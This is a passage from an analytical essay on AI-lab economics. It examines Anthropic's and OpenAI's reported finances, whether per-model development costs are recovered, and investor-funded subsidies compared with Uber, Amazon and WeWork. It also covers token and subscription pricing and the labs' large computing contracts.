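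According to the filing, Anthropic made a profit of $974 million even after counting stock pay, which answers the objection about stock pay. The objection about the discount is harder to dismiss. Two months at full price would have cost $2.5 billion, so a discount of more than 39 percent would have been worth more than the entire profit. But a customer that is still setting up may not be able to use all the capacity yet, and paying less for less computing is not a subsidy.

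Analytics Drift also predicted that Anthropic would have to get more out of each dollar of revenue once SpaceX charged the full price. That was a good prediction, since computing costs rose by $4.3 billion in the third quarter, when SpaceX's bill at the full price would have been $3.75 billion, and revenue per dollar of computing fell from $2.08 to $1.72. The SpaceX contract may make up much of the $5.0 billion that Anthropic calls short-term, since either side can cancel it on 90 days' notice.

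Even at the full price, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of $1.4 billion in the third quarter if it had not matched its employees' donations. The discount may well have determined which quarter was profitable first, but it doesn't explain why the business was close to profitable.

### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI has not published accounts, but somebody leaked its audited 2025 statements to Ed Zitron, a blogger and public relations consultant who is one of the AI industry's harshest critics. Zitron published them on his blog, Where's Your Ed At, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times verified the documents.

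| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |
| Gross margin | 28% | 43% |

OpenAI's net loss, like Anthropic's, was much larger than its operating loss. The net loss was $60.4 billion, of which $38.5 billion was attributable to the company itself. Cape Fear Advisors takes the gap of roughly $40 billion between the two losses as a sign of the same kind of revaluation. About 81 percent of the cost of revenue went to Microsoft, both a supplier and a shareholder, so OpenAI's gross margin depends heavily on the terms of that relationship.

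More recent figures come from investor documents reported by the Wall Street Journal and relayed in 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). OpenAI's revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter of 2026, to $10.0 billion, while its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. On that measure, OpenAI therefore lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 a quarter earlier. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock pay. With stock pay included, OpenAI lost $13.5 billion, or $1.35 per dollar of revenue, compared with $1.60 in 2025.

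On the adjusted measure, Anthropic made 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the same quarter. OpenAI spent about $6 billion more than Anthropic in total and took in $7 billion less. One likely reason is that OpenAI has more free users, but a company's total loss isn't enough to tell how much of it paid for free users and how much for research.

OpenAI's run rate is also less certain than its quarterly revenue. Landymore reports that in October OpenAI put it at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Parekh's late-November figure of about $70 billion matches the older number, so it may rest on a looser definition of run rate. Annualized third-quarter revenue is only $40 billion.

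### What Zitron got right and wrong

Zitron had long argued that the labs lose money even on customers who pay. On a podcast in November 2025, he said that OpenAI's inference alone cost two or three times its revenue. Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* replied that the leaked accounts refute this, because OpenAI earned $13.07 billion and spent only $7.5 billion delivering its products.

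Several readers of that article suspected that OpenAI had booked free users' inference under sales and marketing, which would make its gross margin look better. Their suspicion is plausible. Notes to Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho's *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026), an Epoch AI study, cite reports that OpenAI spent around $4.5 billion on inference for paying users in 2025 and around $4 billion on inference for free users. They also cite an unconfirmed agreement to give Microsoft about 20 percent of revenue, which would be $2.6 billion. Inference for paying users and Microsoft's share add up to $7.1 billion, so including another $4 billion would exceed the $7.5 billion cost of revenue. The sales and marketing line is large enough to include it. But The Information describes OpenAI's bookkeeping differently, so the matter is unsettled.

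It makes a great difference to the margin:

| Costs subtracted from OpenAI's 2025 revenue | Margin |
|---|---|
| Inference for paying users only | 66% |
| Cost of revenue, as reported | 43% |
| Cost of revenue plus $4 billion for free users | 12% |
| Cost of revenue plus all sales and marketing | −1% |
| Cost of revenue plus research and development | −104% |

Even if all of OpenAI's sales and marketing spending was really inference, serving all users would have cost about as much as its revenue. For inference to cost twice its revenue, about two-thirds of its research budget would also have had to be hidden inference spending. Zitron's claim about inference was therefore almost certainly wrong, though the readers had good reason to distrust the 43 percent figure.

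Zitron was also wrong about revenue. Pixel Envy's *Credit Where Credit Is Due* cites his claim that OpenAI's revenue was only $2.27 billion in the first half of 2025. If that were right, OpenAI would have had to earn $10.8 billion in the second half, nearly five times as much, to reach its audited total for the year.

Zitron has a stronger case when he complains that reported margins are inconsistent. Where's Your Ed At's *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble Vol. 2* contrasts a report of a 50 to 55 percent gross margin for Anthropic at the end of 2023 with a later report of 38 percent for September 2024. Both figures may be correct under different definitions of gross margin, but an investor who sees only one could easily be misled.

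According to Obsolete, Zitron argued after the leak that training costs belong in the gross margin. This is a better argument than the one about inference, because a lab has to keep training new models to keep its customers. Obsolete replies that the distinction between training and inference costs still matters. If each customer costs more than they pay, growth increases the losses, but if each customer brings in a surplus, enough growth can cover any fixed cost.

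With a gross margin of 43 percent, OpenAI would need about $62 billion of revenue to break even, almost five times its 2025 revenue, even if all its other costs stayed at their 2025 level. But research and development spending grew to two and a half times its 2024 level that year. Revenue grew faster, so this spending fell from $2.11 to $1.47 per dollar of revenue, but it still exceeded revenue.

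### Whether a model earns back its cost before it is replaced

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a well-known answer to the charge that labs lose money, which is to treat each model as a business of its own. Dubach, in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, discusses a version in which every model returns twice what it cost to train, while each new model costs ten times as much as the last:

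| Year | Return from the previous model | Cost of the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 2 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 3 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

Every model earns twice what the company spent on it, yet the company's loss grows each year. If the company stopped building bigger models, it would collect $20 billion in the fourth year. Dubach objects that the last model might never earn that $20 billion if open models become comparable within six months.

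Sevilla and colleagues tested Amodei's idea on GPT-5, which was OpenAI's main model from August 7 to December 11, 2025. Companies don't publish accounts for single models, so they counted everything OpenAI sold in those four months:

1. Revenue was about $6 billion.
2. Inference for paying and free users cost about $4 billion, which left a gross profit of $2 billion.
3. Staff, marketing and administration for the products on sale cost about $1.7 billion, so OpenAI roughly broke even before research and before paying Microsoft its share.
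4. In the four months before the launch, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development.

The return over the model's life is

*(gross profit − development cost) ÷ development cost = (2 − 5) ÷ 5 = −60 percent*

GPT-5 made $0.5 billion of gross profit a month, so it needed ten months to recover its development cost but had only four. Competition was part of the reason it had so little time, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

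The result depends on how long the model lasts and how much it earns on each sale. Keeping GPT-5's revenue of $1.5 billion a month and its $5 billion development cost gives these returns:

| Time on the market | Gross margin of 33% | Gross margin of 50% | Gross margin of 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | −60% | −40% | +2% |
| 8 months | −20% | +20% | +104% |
| 12 months | +20% | +80% | +206% |

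A model that lasts only four months can still pay for itself, but at this level of revenue it needs a margin as high as the one SemiAnalysis gives for Anthropic's inference.

The $5 billion is the weakest number in the study, as Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge. They assumed that work on GPT-5 began only after OpenAI released its previous reasoning model, o3, in April 2025. The estimate is too low because it omits earlier research that surely contributed to GPT-5, but it is also inflated by some spending on later models. If half of the $5 billion went into later models, GPT-5's return would improve to −20 percent. They also tried counting GPT-5 together with the next model, GPT-5.2. By early 2026 the combined gross profit was about $4 billion against a development cost of more than $7 billion, and they thought three more months of sales might make up the difference.

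Sevilla and colleagues don't regard the loss as a reason for alarm, because a model that loses money can still attract customers and investors for the next one. By their count, Uber lost $32.5 billion before its first profitable year. But this argument depends on the next model having better economics than the last, so investors who accept it are paying for GPT-5 in the hope that a later model, such as GPT-7, will be profitable.

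*AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, attributes the losses to growth. Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing and a gross margin of 50 percent. If it uses 50 units to serve customers, their payments cover the cost of all 100, leaving 50 for research. If the lab triples its computing every year, it will use 150 units to serve customers next year. To spend as much on developing the model as on serving it, the lab needs 150 units for research this year, but it owns only 100. It has to rent the rest or raise money, and it reports a loss even though customers pay twice what it costs to serve them.

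The arithmetic is correct, but the good outcome requires every lab to slow down together. A lab that cuts its research spending to match its gross profit while rivals keep expanding will soon have an inferior model, and its 50 percent margin will shrink.

Anthropic's filing allows the GPT-5 calculation to be repeated for a more successful company. If Anthropic's inference margin was 85 percent throughout, it spent $2.4 billion of its $8.9 billion in computing costs for the first half of 2026 on serving customers, and the other $6.5 billion on developing models and serving free users. Models at most six months old brought in about $13.6 billion of third-quarter revenue. At the same margin, their gross profit for the quarter was $11.5 billion, well above the $6.5 billion. Even with all of the first half's staff, marketing and other costs included, the new models needed only about four months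 to earn back the total.

This estimate is rough, because some of the research behind those models was older and some of the first half's spending went into models that are still unfinished. However, it doesn't depend much on the 85 percent margin. A margin of 60 percent would mean less profit on each sale but also less computing left over for development, so the estimate would still be about four months. Anthropic did much better than OpenAI did with GPT-5, mainly because its revenue was much larger relative to its development spending. Anthropic took in $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter, compared with $1.5 billion for OpenAI during GPT-5's life.

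The next generation of models will have to earn more to cover its costs. On the same assumptions, Anthropic spent about $7.3 billion on computing other than inference for paying customers in the third quarter alone, more than in the whole first half. With the same usage and costs, a 42 percent price cut would have reduced third-quarter revenue to the size of the computing bill, leaving nothing for staff. The average price that Ramp's business customers paid for AI fell by about 41 percent between March and September, so Anthropic's profit depends on cutting the cost of each answer about as fast as competition lowers the price.

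## How investors' money pays for low prices

When a young company's prices fall below its costs, its investors usually cover the difference. They may keep doing so for years because low prices can make the company's shares more valuable.

Suppose a startup charges each customer $50 a year for a service that costs $80 to provide. Investors value the startup at 20 times its revenue, and each year it sells them new shares that amount to a tenth of the company:

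| Year | Customers | Revenue | Loss | Valuation | Cash raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | $50 million | $30 million | $1 billion | $100 million |
| 2 | 3 million | $150 million | $90 million | $3 billion | $300 million |
| 3 | 9 million | $450 million | $270 million | $9 billion | $900 million |

The low price attracts customers, whose payments increase the startup's valuation. At the higher valuation, the startup can raise enough cash to cover a loss three times as large the next year. An investor who paid $100 million in the first year still owns 8.1 percent of the company in the third, a stake worth $729 million, even though the startup has lost money on every customer.

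The cycle stops when growth slows or investors lose enthusiasm. If investors valued the startup at five times revenue, it would be worth $2.25 billion in year three, and it would have to sell 36 percent of itself to cover the $810 million it expects to lose the following year. It could end the losses by charging $80, but nobody knows how many of the 9 million customers would stay, because the accounts only record how much people buy at $50. If 2 million stayed, revenue would fall to $160 million.

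### Telling a subsidy from efficiency

A company can also charge little because its costs are low. Rolfes (2026) points out in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* that a price list looks the same in both cases, so an outsider has to compare the price with something else.

One way to judge a price is to compare it with variable cost, the cost a company would avoid by not serving the customer. If a request sells for $1 and uses 60 cents of computing, each extra request leaves 40 cents toward research and salaries. If it sells for 50 cents, the company loses 10 cents on each extra request. A company has no reason to keep charging that little unless it expects its costs to fall, its price to rise, or the sale to bring in money some other way.

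The total cost of a request also includes a share of fixed costs such as research, training and staff. If that share is 80 cents and the variable cost is 60 cents, the total is $1.40, and a price of $1 doesn't cover it. If the number of requests doubles, the share of fixed costs falls to 40 cents and the company breaks even at $1. Growth does not help a company whose price is below its variable cost.

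A price rise gives better evidence than either comparison because it shows what customers will pay. If the price goes up 40 percent and usage falls 10 percent, revenue rises by 26 percent. If usage falls 60 percent, revenue drops by 44 percent, and much of the earlier demand existed only at the low price. This evidence is hard to interpret in AI because labs often release a better model and change the price at the same time.

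A healthy company may sell below cost. An introductory offer, such as a free first month, costs the seller a limited amount and ends on a date the customer knows. A company may also sell below cost while it learns to produce more cheaply. Suppose a product costs $100 to make at first, and each doubling of total output lowers the cost by 20 percent. A company that charges $50 from the start loses money until the fourth doubling, when the cost reaches $41 and the company makes a profit without raising its price.

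Predatory pricing is different because it depends on rivals leaving the market. The predator sells below cost until they do, then charges more than it could have while competing with them. In 1993 the US Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs must prove both that the price was below cost and that the predator had a realistic prospect of recovering its losses. Hardly any plaintiff has proved both since. *Predatory Pricing* (Bolton, Brodley and Riordan, 2000) proposed a test that keeps both requirements but lets a company defend a low price by showing that it expanded the market.

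### How investors can profit from losses that are never recovered

Economists at the University of Chicago long argued that predatory pricing makes no sense. A predator with 75 percent of the market sells three times as much as all its rivals together, so it also loses about three times as much. The rivals can close temporarily and reopen when the price rises.

Wansley and Weinstein (2023), in *Venture Predation*, reply that this overlooks who pays for the losses. They describe a strategy in three steps:

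1. Venture capitalists give a startup a large amount of cash.
2. The startup sells below cost, drives out rivals and takes over the market.
3. The venture capitalists, and often the founders, sell their shares to people who believe the startup will eventually recover its losses through higher prices.

The early investors make their money in the third step, whether or not the buyers are right. Venture funds also have good reasons to take the risk, because they typically last ten years, which leaves five or six between buying a stake and selling it, and they need one or two enormous successes to make up for many failures. Because private companies publish no accounts, rivals may believe that a startup has found a cheaper way to operate when it is only spending investors' cash.

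The venture firm Benchmark invested $9 million in the ride-hailing company Uber in 2011. Wansley and Weinstein report that Benchmark eventually made about $5.8 billion, before Uber had a full year of operating profit. The founder Travis Kalanick sold $1.4 billion of shares before Uber went public.

The main objection is that later investors won't pay much for a company's shares if they can see that its growth depends on selling below cost, and venture capitalists who expect this won't fund the losses. Wansley and Weinstein answer that these companies look hopeless only in hindsight. Monopoly profits are so large that even a small chance of them can justify a high share price.

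That answer explains why sensible people buy the shares, but it also weakens the accusation. If the buyers understand the odds and pay a fair price, the early investors have only sold a risky asset. The theory is more troubling when buyers lack information, which public accounts help to provide. Bankers had talked of listing Uber at $120 billion. After it published its accounts in 2019, it listed at $82.4 billion and ended its first day of trading at $69.7 billion.

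Anthropic fits the theory poorly so far. Existing shareholders received only about $1.9 billion of the $93.5 billion raised in its November listing, although they may sell much more later. Its accounts are now public, and it has little chance of driving out Google or Meta, which can pay for AI with their advertising profits. A lab that sells below cost to win customers from such rivals may never recover the money.

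### What happened to Uber

Uber raised around $24 billion from private investors and used much of it to lower fares and pay drivers more. The results through 2018 come from Wansley and Weinstein, and those for 2022 and 2023 come from City AM's *Uber reports first ever full-year operating profit*.

| Year | Operating result |
|---|---|
| 2014 | −$0.6 billion |
| 2015 | −$1.3 billion |
| 2016 | −$3.0 billion |
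| 2017 | −$4.1 billion |
| 2018 | −$3.0 billion |
| 2022 | −$1.8 billion |
| 2023 | +$1.1 billion |

The first five operating losses add up to $12.0 billion. Quartz's *Famously unprofitable Amazon has nothing on Uber* gives a total of $6.8 billion for the same years because it uses net results, which include a large one-time gain in 2018 from Uber's sale of foreign businesses. The operating losses are a better guide to the subsidy, though they also include spending on self-driving cars, which cost Uber over $2.5 billion before it abandoned the project.

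The price of a ride with Uber or its rival Lyft rose 92 percent between January 2018 and July 2021. The end of the discounts can't explain all of this, since CNBC, which reported the figure, attributed the rise to a shortage of drivers. Customers kept coming despite the higher prices. Uber's trips rose by nearly a quarter in 2023, to 9.4 billion, although that total includes deliveries and some of the growth was probably a recovery from the pandemic.

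Uber has stayed profitable, though Wansley and Weinstein doubted in 2023 that its new profits would last. In February 2024 the company said it would buy back up to $7 billion of its shares, as Lung (2024) reported in *Uber’s first profitable year brings another milestone*. Uber reported $9.8 billion of free cash flow for 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 its operating profit was $1.4 billion, 30 percent more than a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026).

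It is less clear whether investors as a group have got their money back. Uber's accumulated deficit, which is all its past losses minus all its past profits, fell from $32.8 billion at the end of 2022 to $10.6 billion at the end of 2025, according to company filings collected in edgar.tools' *Uber Technologies, Inc*. Part of the improvement came from tax benefits, including $4.9 billion in one quarter. To earn 10 percent a year on the $12.0 billion Uber lost between 2014 and 2018, investors would need about $30 billion by the end of 2026. Uber's present cash flow could cover that in a few years, but that figure leaves out the billions the company lost between 2019 and 2022.

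Some barrier must have stopped a cheaper newcomer from taking Uber's customers once fares rose. Wansley and Weinstein thought the barrier was minimal, because Lyft and the taxi companies had similar apps and many riders and drivers used more than one. Szumski (2026), in *Uber Earnings*, attributes Uber's protection to a "flywheel", in which more riders attract more drivers, which shortens the wait and attracts more riders. A newcomer would have to pay to attract both riders and drivers, city by city, until its waits were as short as Uber's.

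Uber also had only one large competitor left in the United States. Lyft held about a quarter of the market, and its public shareholders also wanted the losses to end. Uber survived the end of its subsidy, but its operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was still only 2.3 percent of the value of its customers' orders, less than a monopoly would earn.

The AI labs can't count on the same protection, since their network effects are weak and many businesses already pay two labs.

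### Why Amazon's losses were different from WeWork's

Amazon, which people often cite to defend a company's losses, lost much less in its early years than Uber did. Its largest early loss was $1.4 billion in 2000, or about $2 billion after inflation, while Uber lost $4.5 billion in 2017, according to Fortune (2018). Amazon also spent heavily on warehouses and software that made later orders cheaper to fulfill, so it could keep its prices low after it stopped needing investors' money.

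WeWork leased office space for long terms, furnished it and rented it out for short ones. Wansley and Weinstein found that it opened next to competing offices and offered their tenants extremely cheap deals. Investors valued WeWork at $47 billion in 2019, but growth did little to lower its cost per tenant, because each additional tenant needed more floor space. A new tenant in Indonesia didn't make the service more useful to one in Texas, and both could leave at short notice. The business unraveled soon after WeWork published its accounts, and its largest backer, SoftBank, reported a loss of $4.7 billion.

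The scooter rental company Bird had the same problem in a simpler form. By its own figures, it lost $9.66 for every $10 of revenue. It more than doubled its price per minute in 2019 but never regained its earlier growth.

An AI lab's losses leave behind fewer physical assets than Amazon's did, because suppliers often own the computers. The lab's models soon go out of date, so what remains is mainly research knowledge, software and relationships with customers. Rivals have already copied some of the research and won over some of the customers.

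### Which AI products investors subsidize

A lab sells the same models in several ways, and the answer differs for each:

| Product | Does revenue cover the cost of serving it? | Who covers a shortfall? |
|---|---|---|
| Top models, billed by the token | Yes, by a wide margin | No shortfall |
| Cheapest models, billed by the token | Uncertain | Investors, or profits from a parent company's other businesses |
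| Flat-rate plans, all subscribers together | Probably at Anthropic, unknown at OpenAI | Other customers or investors |
| Flat-rate plans, heaviest users | No | Lighter subscribers, other customers or investors |
| Free chatbots | Only if advertising brings in enough | Paying customers or investors |

#### Models billed by the token

Rolfes estimated in July 2026 that serving a frontier model costs $6 to $8 per million tokens of output. Taking $7 as the cost gives the following margins:

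| Model | List price per million output tokens | Estimated margin |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | $4.25 | −65% |
| xAI's Grok 4.5 | $6 | −17% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna | $6 | −17% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | $12 | 42% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | $25 | 72% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | 77% |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | $50 | 86% |

The top of the table is convincing because Anthropic would still make money on each Opus request at the list price even if serving it cost twice as much as Rolfes estimates.

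The negative margins are much weaker evidence, because Rolfes applies one serving cost to every model. Luna, OpenAI's budget model, is probably far cheaper to run than Sol. The method also leaves out what customers pay for input, the text a model reads. In Rolfes's typical agent task, a model reads 60,000 tokens and writes 12,000. OpenAI receives 13.2 cents for that task on Luna, and writing the output costs 8.4 cents at $7 per million tokens. OpenAI makes money if reading the input costs less than 4.8 cents, which is possible because reading is much cheaper than writing.

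Rolfes also argues that prices fell too fast for efficiency to explain. Each generation of models cuts serving costs by a factor of two or three, while the cheap models are priced at a quarter of the expensive ones. But this compares a budget model with a premium one, and a budget model's lower price doesn't show that its maker is losing money. A fair test would track the price and the cost of the same level of capability over time.

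If Meta does sell below cost, it could keep prices low for longer than a startup could. Rolfes points out that Meta can cover the losses with advertising revenue and doesn't need to make a profit on the model itself. A venture-funded rival has to match those prices with investors' money, which may run out.

#### Flat-rate plans

In June 2026 SemiAnalysis calculated that a $200 monthly Claude plan could consume tokens worth $8,000 at list price. Caswell (2026), in *'The math doesn't work'*, wrote in Tom's Guide that heavy users of ChatGPT and Claude were getting an enormous discount. The lab's own cost is much lower than the list price. If it spends a quarter of that price on computing, a subscriber who uses the whole allowance costs it $2,000 a month, or $1,800 more than the subscriber pays. Most subscribers use much less.

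A $20 plan shows how the losses and profits combine. Assume that the plan includes Opus 4.8, that each task is like Rolfes's example, with a list price of 60 cents, and that serving it costs 15 cents:

| Subscriber | Tasks a month | Value at list price | Cost to the lab | Lab's result on $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 20 | $12 | $3 | +$17 |
| Regular | 100 | $60 | $15 | +$5 |
| Heavy | 800 | $480 | $120 | −$100 |

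With 70 light, 20 regular and 10 heavy subscribers, the lab makes $290 a month. Each heavy user gets $480 of service for $20, but the light users' fees cover the difference and investors pay nothing. If five of the light users start running agents all day, the lab loses $295 a month. A limit of 400 tasks a month per subscriber would then turn that loss into a profit of $605.

Agents make this change likely because they can keep working overnight, while a person typing questions can only use so much. Light users also have a reason to leave, since their $20 buys only $12 of service at list price. In June 2026 Google cut its cheapest AI plan from $7.99 to $4.99 a month, and Meta introduced paid plans from $7.99, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026). If low prices elsewhere attract the light users, the lab is left with the users who are expensive to serve.

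Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, estimate that subscriptions bring in about 10 percent of Anthropic's revenue but can take more than 40 percent of the computing it uses for inference. They call the plans highly subsidized. Combining their estimate with the 85 percent inference margin that other SemiAnalysts gave for Anthropic suggests something milder:

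| Per $100 of Anthropic's revenue | Revenue | Inference cost | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | $10 | $6 | $4 |
| Everything else | $90 | $9 | $81 |

Anthropic's subscribers pay a sixth as much per unit of computing as other customers, but as a group they cover the cost of serving them. They contribute very little to research and salaries, which are funded mostly by customers who pay by the token. If Anthropic's overall inference margin were below 75 percent, subscriptions would lose money even before research costs.

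Subscriptions make up a larger share of OpenAI's revenue, so equally generous subscription terms would hurt it more. Since OpenAI also loses money overall, its investors are more likely to be paying for some of that generosity.

#### Usage limits and the move to metered billing

Labs can raise the effective price of a subscription without changing the monthly fee. A plan gives each subscriber a set number of credits, and different models and types of token use them up at different rates. A lab can change these rates without announcing it, and most subscribers see only a meter that runs from 0 to 100 percent over five hours or seven days. To find out what the meter measures, Megalaa and colleagues sent many requests that used mainly one type of token and recorded how far the meter moved.

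During 2026 the labs made heavy use more expensive. *为什么AI服务订阅制，注定会走向消亡？* (张勇毅, 2026), a Chinese article that predicts the end of AI subscriptions, reports the April and June changes. Megalaa and colleagues report the last one.

| When | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2 | OpenAI began to bill its coding tool Codex by the token instead of by the message |
| April 4 | Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their allowance to run agent software made by other companies |
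| June 9 | Anthropic announced that subscribers could use its new model Fable 5 for two weeks and would then have to pay by the token |
| By October | OpenAI halved the usage included in its $200 plan |

Halving an allowance doubles the price per task for people who reach the limit and changes nothing for everyone else. A lab would do this if it wanted to lose less on its heaviest users, so the changes support the view that those users had been paying less than it cost to serve them.

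But competition kept the labs from making all the cuts they wanted. OpenAI repeatedly reset its users' limits early, which gave them extra usage for free. Megalaa and colleagues attribute part of the recent surge in Codex's popularity to the goodwill from these resets, and say the resets forced Anthropic to abandon several planned cuts. In October, Claude subscribers could still see a separate meter for Fable, so Anthropic had apparently also dropped its plan to remove Fable from subscriptions. Anthropic's plans offered at least five times as much usage for the money as OpenAI's.

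Some of the growth in coding tools comes from generous usage limits, and part of it will probably be lost when the limits tighten, though how much is unknown. TokenPlans' *The allowance wall* (2026) collected complaints from subscribers to several coding products who had used up their allowance, and some said they had cancelled. These complaints don't show how many people left, because satisfied customers rarely post about their limits. A lab could measure the loss by lowering the limits for a random group of subscribers and comparing their cancellation rate over the next few months with that of other subscribers.

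#### Free plans and advertising

*What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (Bisaha, 2026) reports that only 3 percent of American households paid for AI for personal use in mid-2026. Nearly everyone else who uses a chatbot at home does so for free or through work, so ChatGPT's large user base is weak evidence of what people would pay.

Free users always pay less than the variable cost of serving them, but a company can earn revenue from them in other ways. Google's search engine was free for years before advertising made it extremely profitable, and OpenAI has shown ads in ChatGPT since February 2026. Inference for free users reportedly cost about $4 billion in 2025, which is roughly how much the ads have to earn in a year to cover it. That is $5 for each of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the end of 2025. The true figure per free user is somewhat higher, because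 the 800 million includes subscribers and ChatGPT had fewer users earlier in the year.

Five dollars a year from each free user is a modest target for an advertising business, but it would cover only inference, and the target rises if OpenAI gives free users better models or lets them run agents. Advertisers pay most to reach people who are about to buy something, but many ChatGPT conversations are about homework, code or personal problems. Until OpenAI publishes its advertising revenue per free user, the free plan is the clearest example of a product that needs a subsidy.

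## Whether large computing contracts keep rivals out

A lab may keep its profits even when rivals can copy its models and customers can leave, provided few other companies can afford to compete. Anthropic and OpenAI have each promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing. These contracts may protect them from rivals with less money, but could also ruin either company if its revenue falls short.

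### How a high cost of competing protects the leaders

A large lab can spread its fixed costs over more sales. If keeping a model competitive costs $10 billion a year, a lab with $100 billion of revenue spends 10 cents of each dollar on it, and a lab with $20 billion spends 50 cents. Computing reserved in advance is also a fixed cost, so it takes a smaller share of revenue as sales grow. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55 percent of revenue a year later. According to the prospectus, the share fell because revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity the company had already reserved (Zinner 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*).

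Chips and power are also scarce. In May, the market research firm IDC (2026) concluded that the open market for Nvidia chips still couldn't fully meet the largest labs' needs. Its evidence was that Anthropic had rented from SpaceX's AI business, a direct competitor, instead of specialist cloud firms. A newcomer without reserved capacity would have to buy whatever is left, probably at a high price. But scarcity ends when suppliers build enough, and until then it threatens the leaders too. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the prospectus's warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own AI products first.

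Kothari thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are building a lasting cost advantage over smaller firms. The Morningstar analysis cites rising training costs, better algorithms, custom chips, and multi-year deals with discounts for buying computing by the gigawatt. Algorithms are the weakest of these barriers, because rivals have copied them within months. The main custom chips belong to Google and Amazon, which can use them to compete with the labs. Training costs and bulk discounts put small firms at a disadvantage, but they don't keep out the largest technology companies.

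The economist John Sutton explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why a market can stay in a few hands however large it grows. In a simple version, customers spend a fixed total of *S*, which *N* identical firms share equally. Competition leaves each firm a margin of 1/*N* before fixed costs, so

*profit of each firm before fixed costs = S ÷ N²*

If customers spend $100 billion and each firm has fixed costs of $5 billion, four firms each earn $6.25 billion before fixed costs and $1.25 billion after. A fifth firm would reduce each firm's profit before fixed costs to $4 billion, so all five would lose money. If the market quadruples to $400 billion and fixed costs stay the same, it has room for eight firms. But if customers strongly prefer the best product, each firm has a reason to spend more on quality as the market grows. If that spending raises each firm's fixed costs to $20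 billion, the market again has room for only four.

Sutton found that even large countries had only a few leading firms in heavily advertised food and drink industries. AI resembles those industries because labs spend more on research as the market grows and customers pay extra for the newest model.

The theory explains why there are few firms, but having few firms doesn't guarantee high profits. In the example, each of the four survivors has $100 billion of revenue and keeps only $5 billion, because it spends most of its margin competing on quality. The theory also assumes that spending on quality wins customers, so the barrier to entry weakens when customers decide that a cheaper model is good enough, as some did in August 2026.

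### Rivals that can pay

Bernstein and Cummings put Anthropic's computing commitments at $795 billion over ten years, or about $80 billion a year if the payments were even. That yearly amount is nearly all of Anthropic's current annualized revenue but, by their comparison, only about 18 percent of Google's annual revenue and 32 percent of Meta's.

Both companies can pay for AI with advertising profits, which is a problem for Sutton's argument and for the labs. In his theory, a fifth firm stays out because it could not recover its fixed costs, but Google doesn't have to recover them from AI alone. It could enter as the fifth firm and accept a loss of $1 billion a year, and each rival would go from a $1.25 billion profit to a $1 billion loss.

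Better algorithms may matter more than bigger budgets. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithms accounted for most of the recent gains in capability. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $210 million, which many startups could raise.

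Kaplan still ranked computing as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two statements are compatible because researchers need a lot of computing to find out which algorithms work. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent roughly $6.5 billion on computing other than inference for paying customers, about 30 times the cost of that one training run. The research before the final run is the expensive part, and a rival that copies the result avoids much of that expense.

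### What the labs have promised to buy

Anthropic's prospectus gives the terms of most of its contracts. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimums from the November 2 amendment. The other rows use figures from Zinner, Parekh and Kahn.

| Anthropic's supplier | Amount | Length | Right to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
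| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Only for a breach, or for capacity Microsoft fails to deliver |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | Either side, on 90 days' notice, after January and March 2027 |
| Broadcom (leases of Google's chips) | about $161 billion | five years | Probably none |
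| Nscale and Lambda | about $85 billion | not given | Parts depend on financing or on a building lease |
| More Google chips, from several providers | $125 billion to $150 billion | delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Depends on delivery and other conditions |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. Forlini gives a lower figure for the Broadcom leases, $125.2 billion, which leaves out interest.

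OpenAI has not published a list of its computing contracts. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) compiled $730.4 billion of them from suppliers' filings and company announcements. The length of the Oracle contract comes from Scott's *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (2026), and the information on the TensorWave deal comes from Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026).

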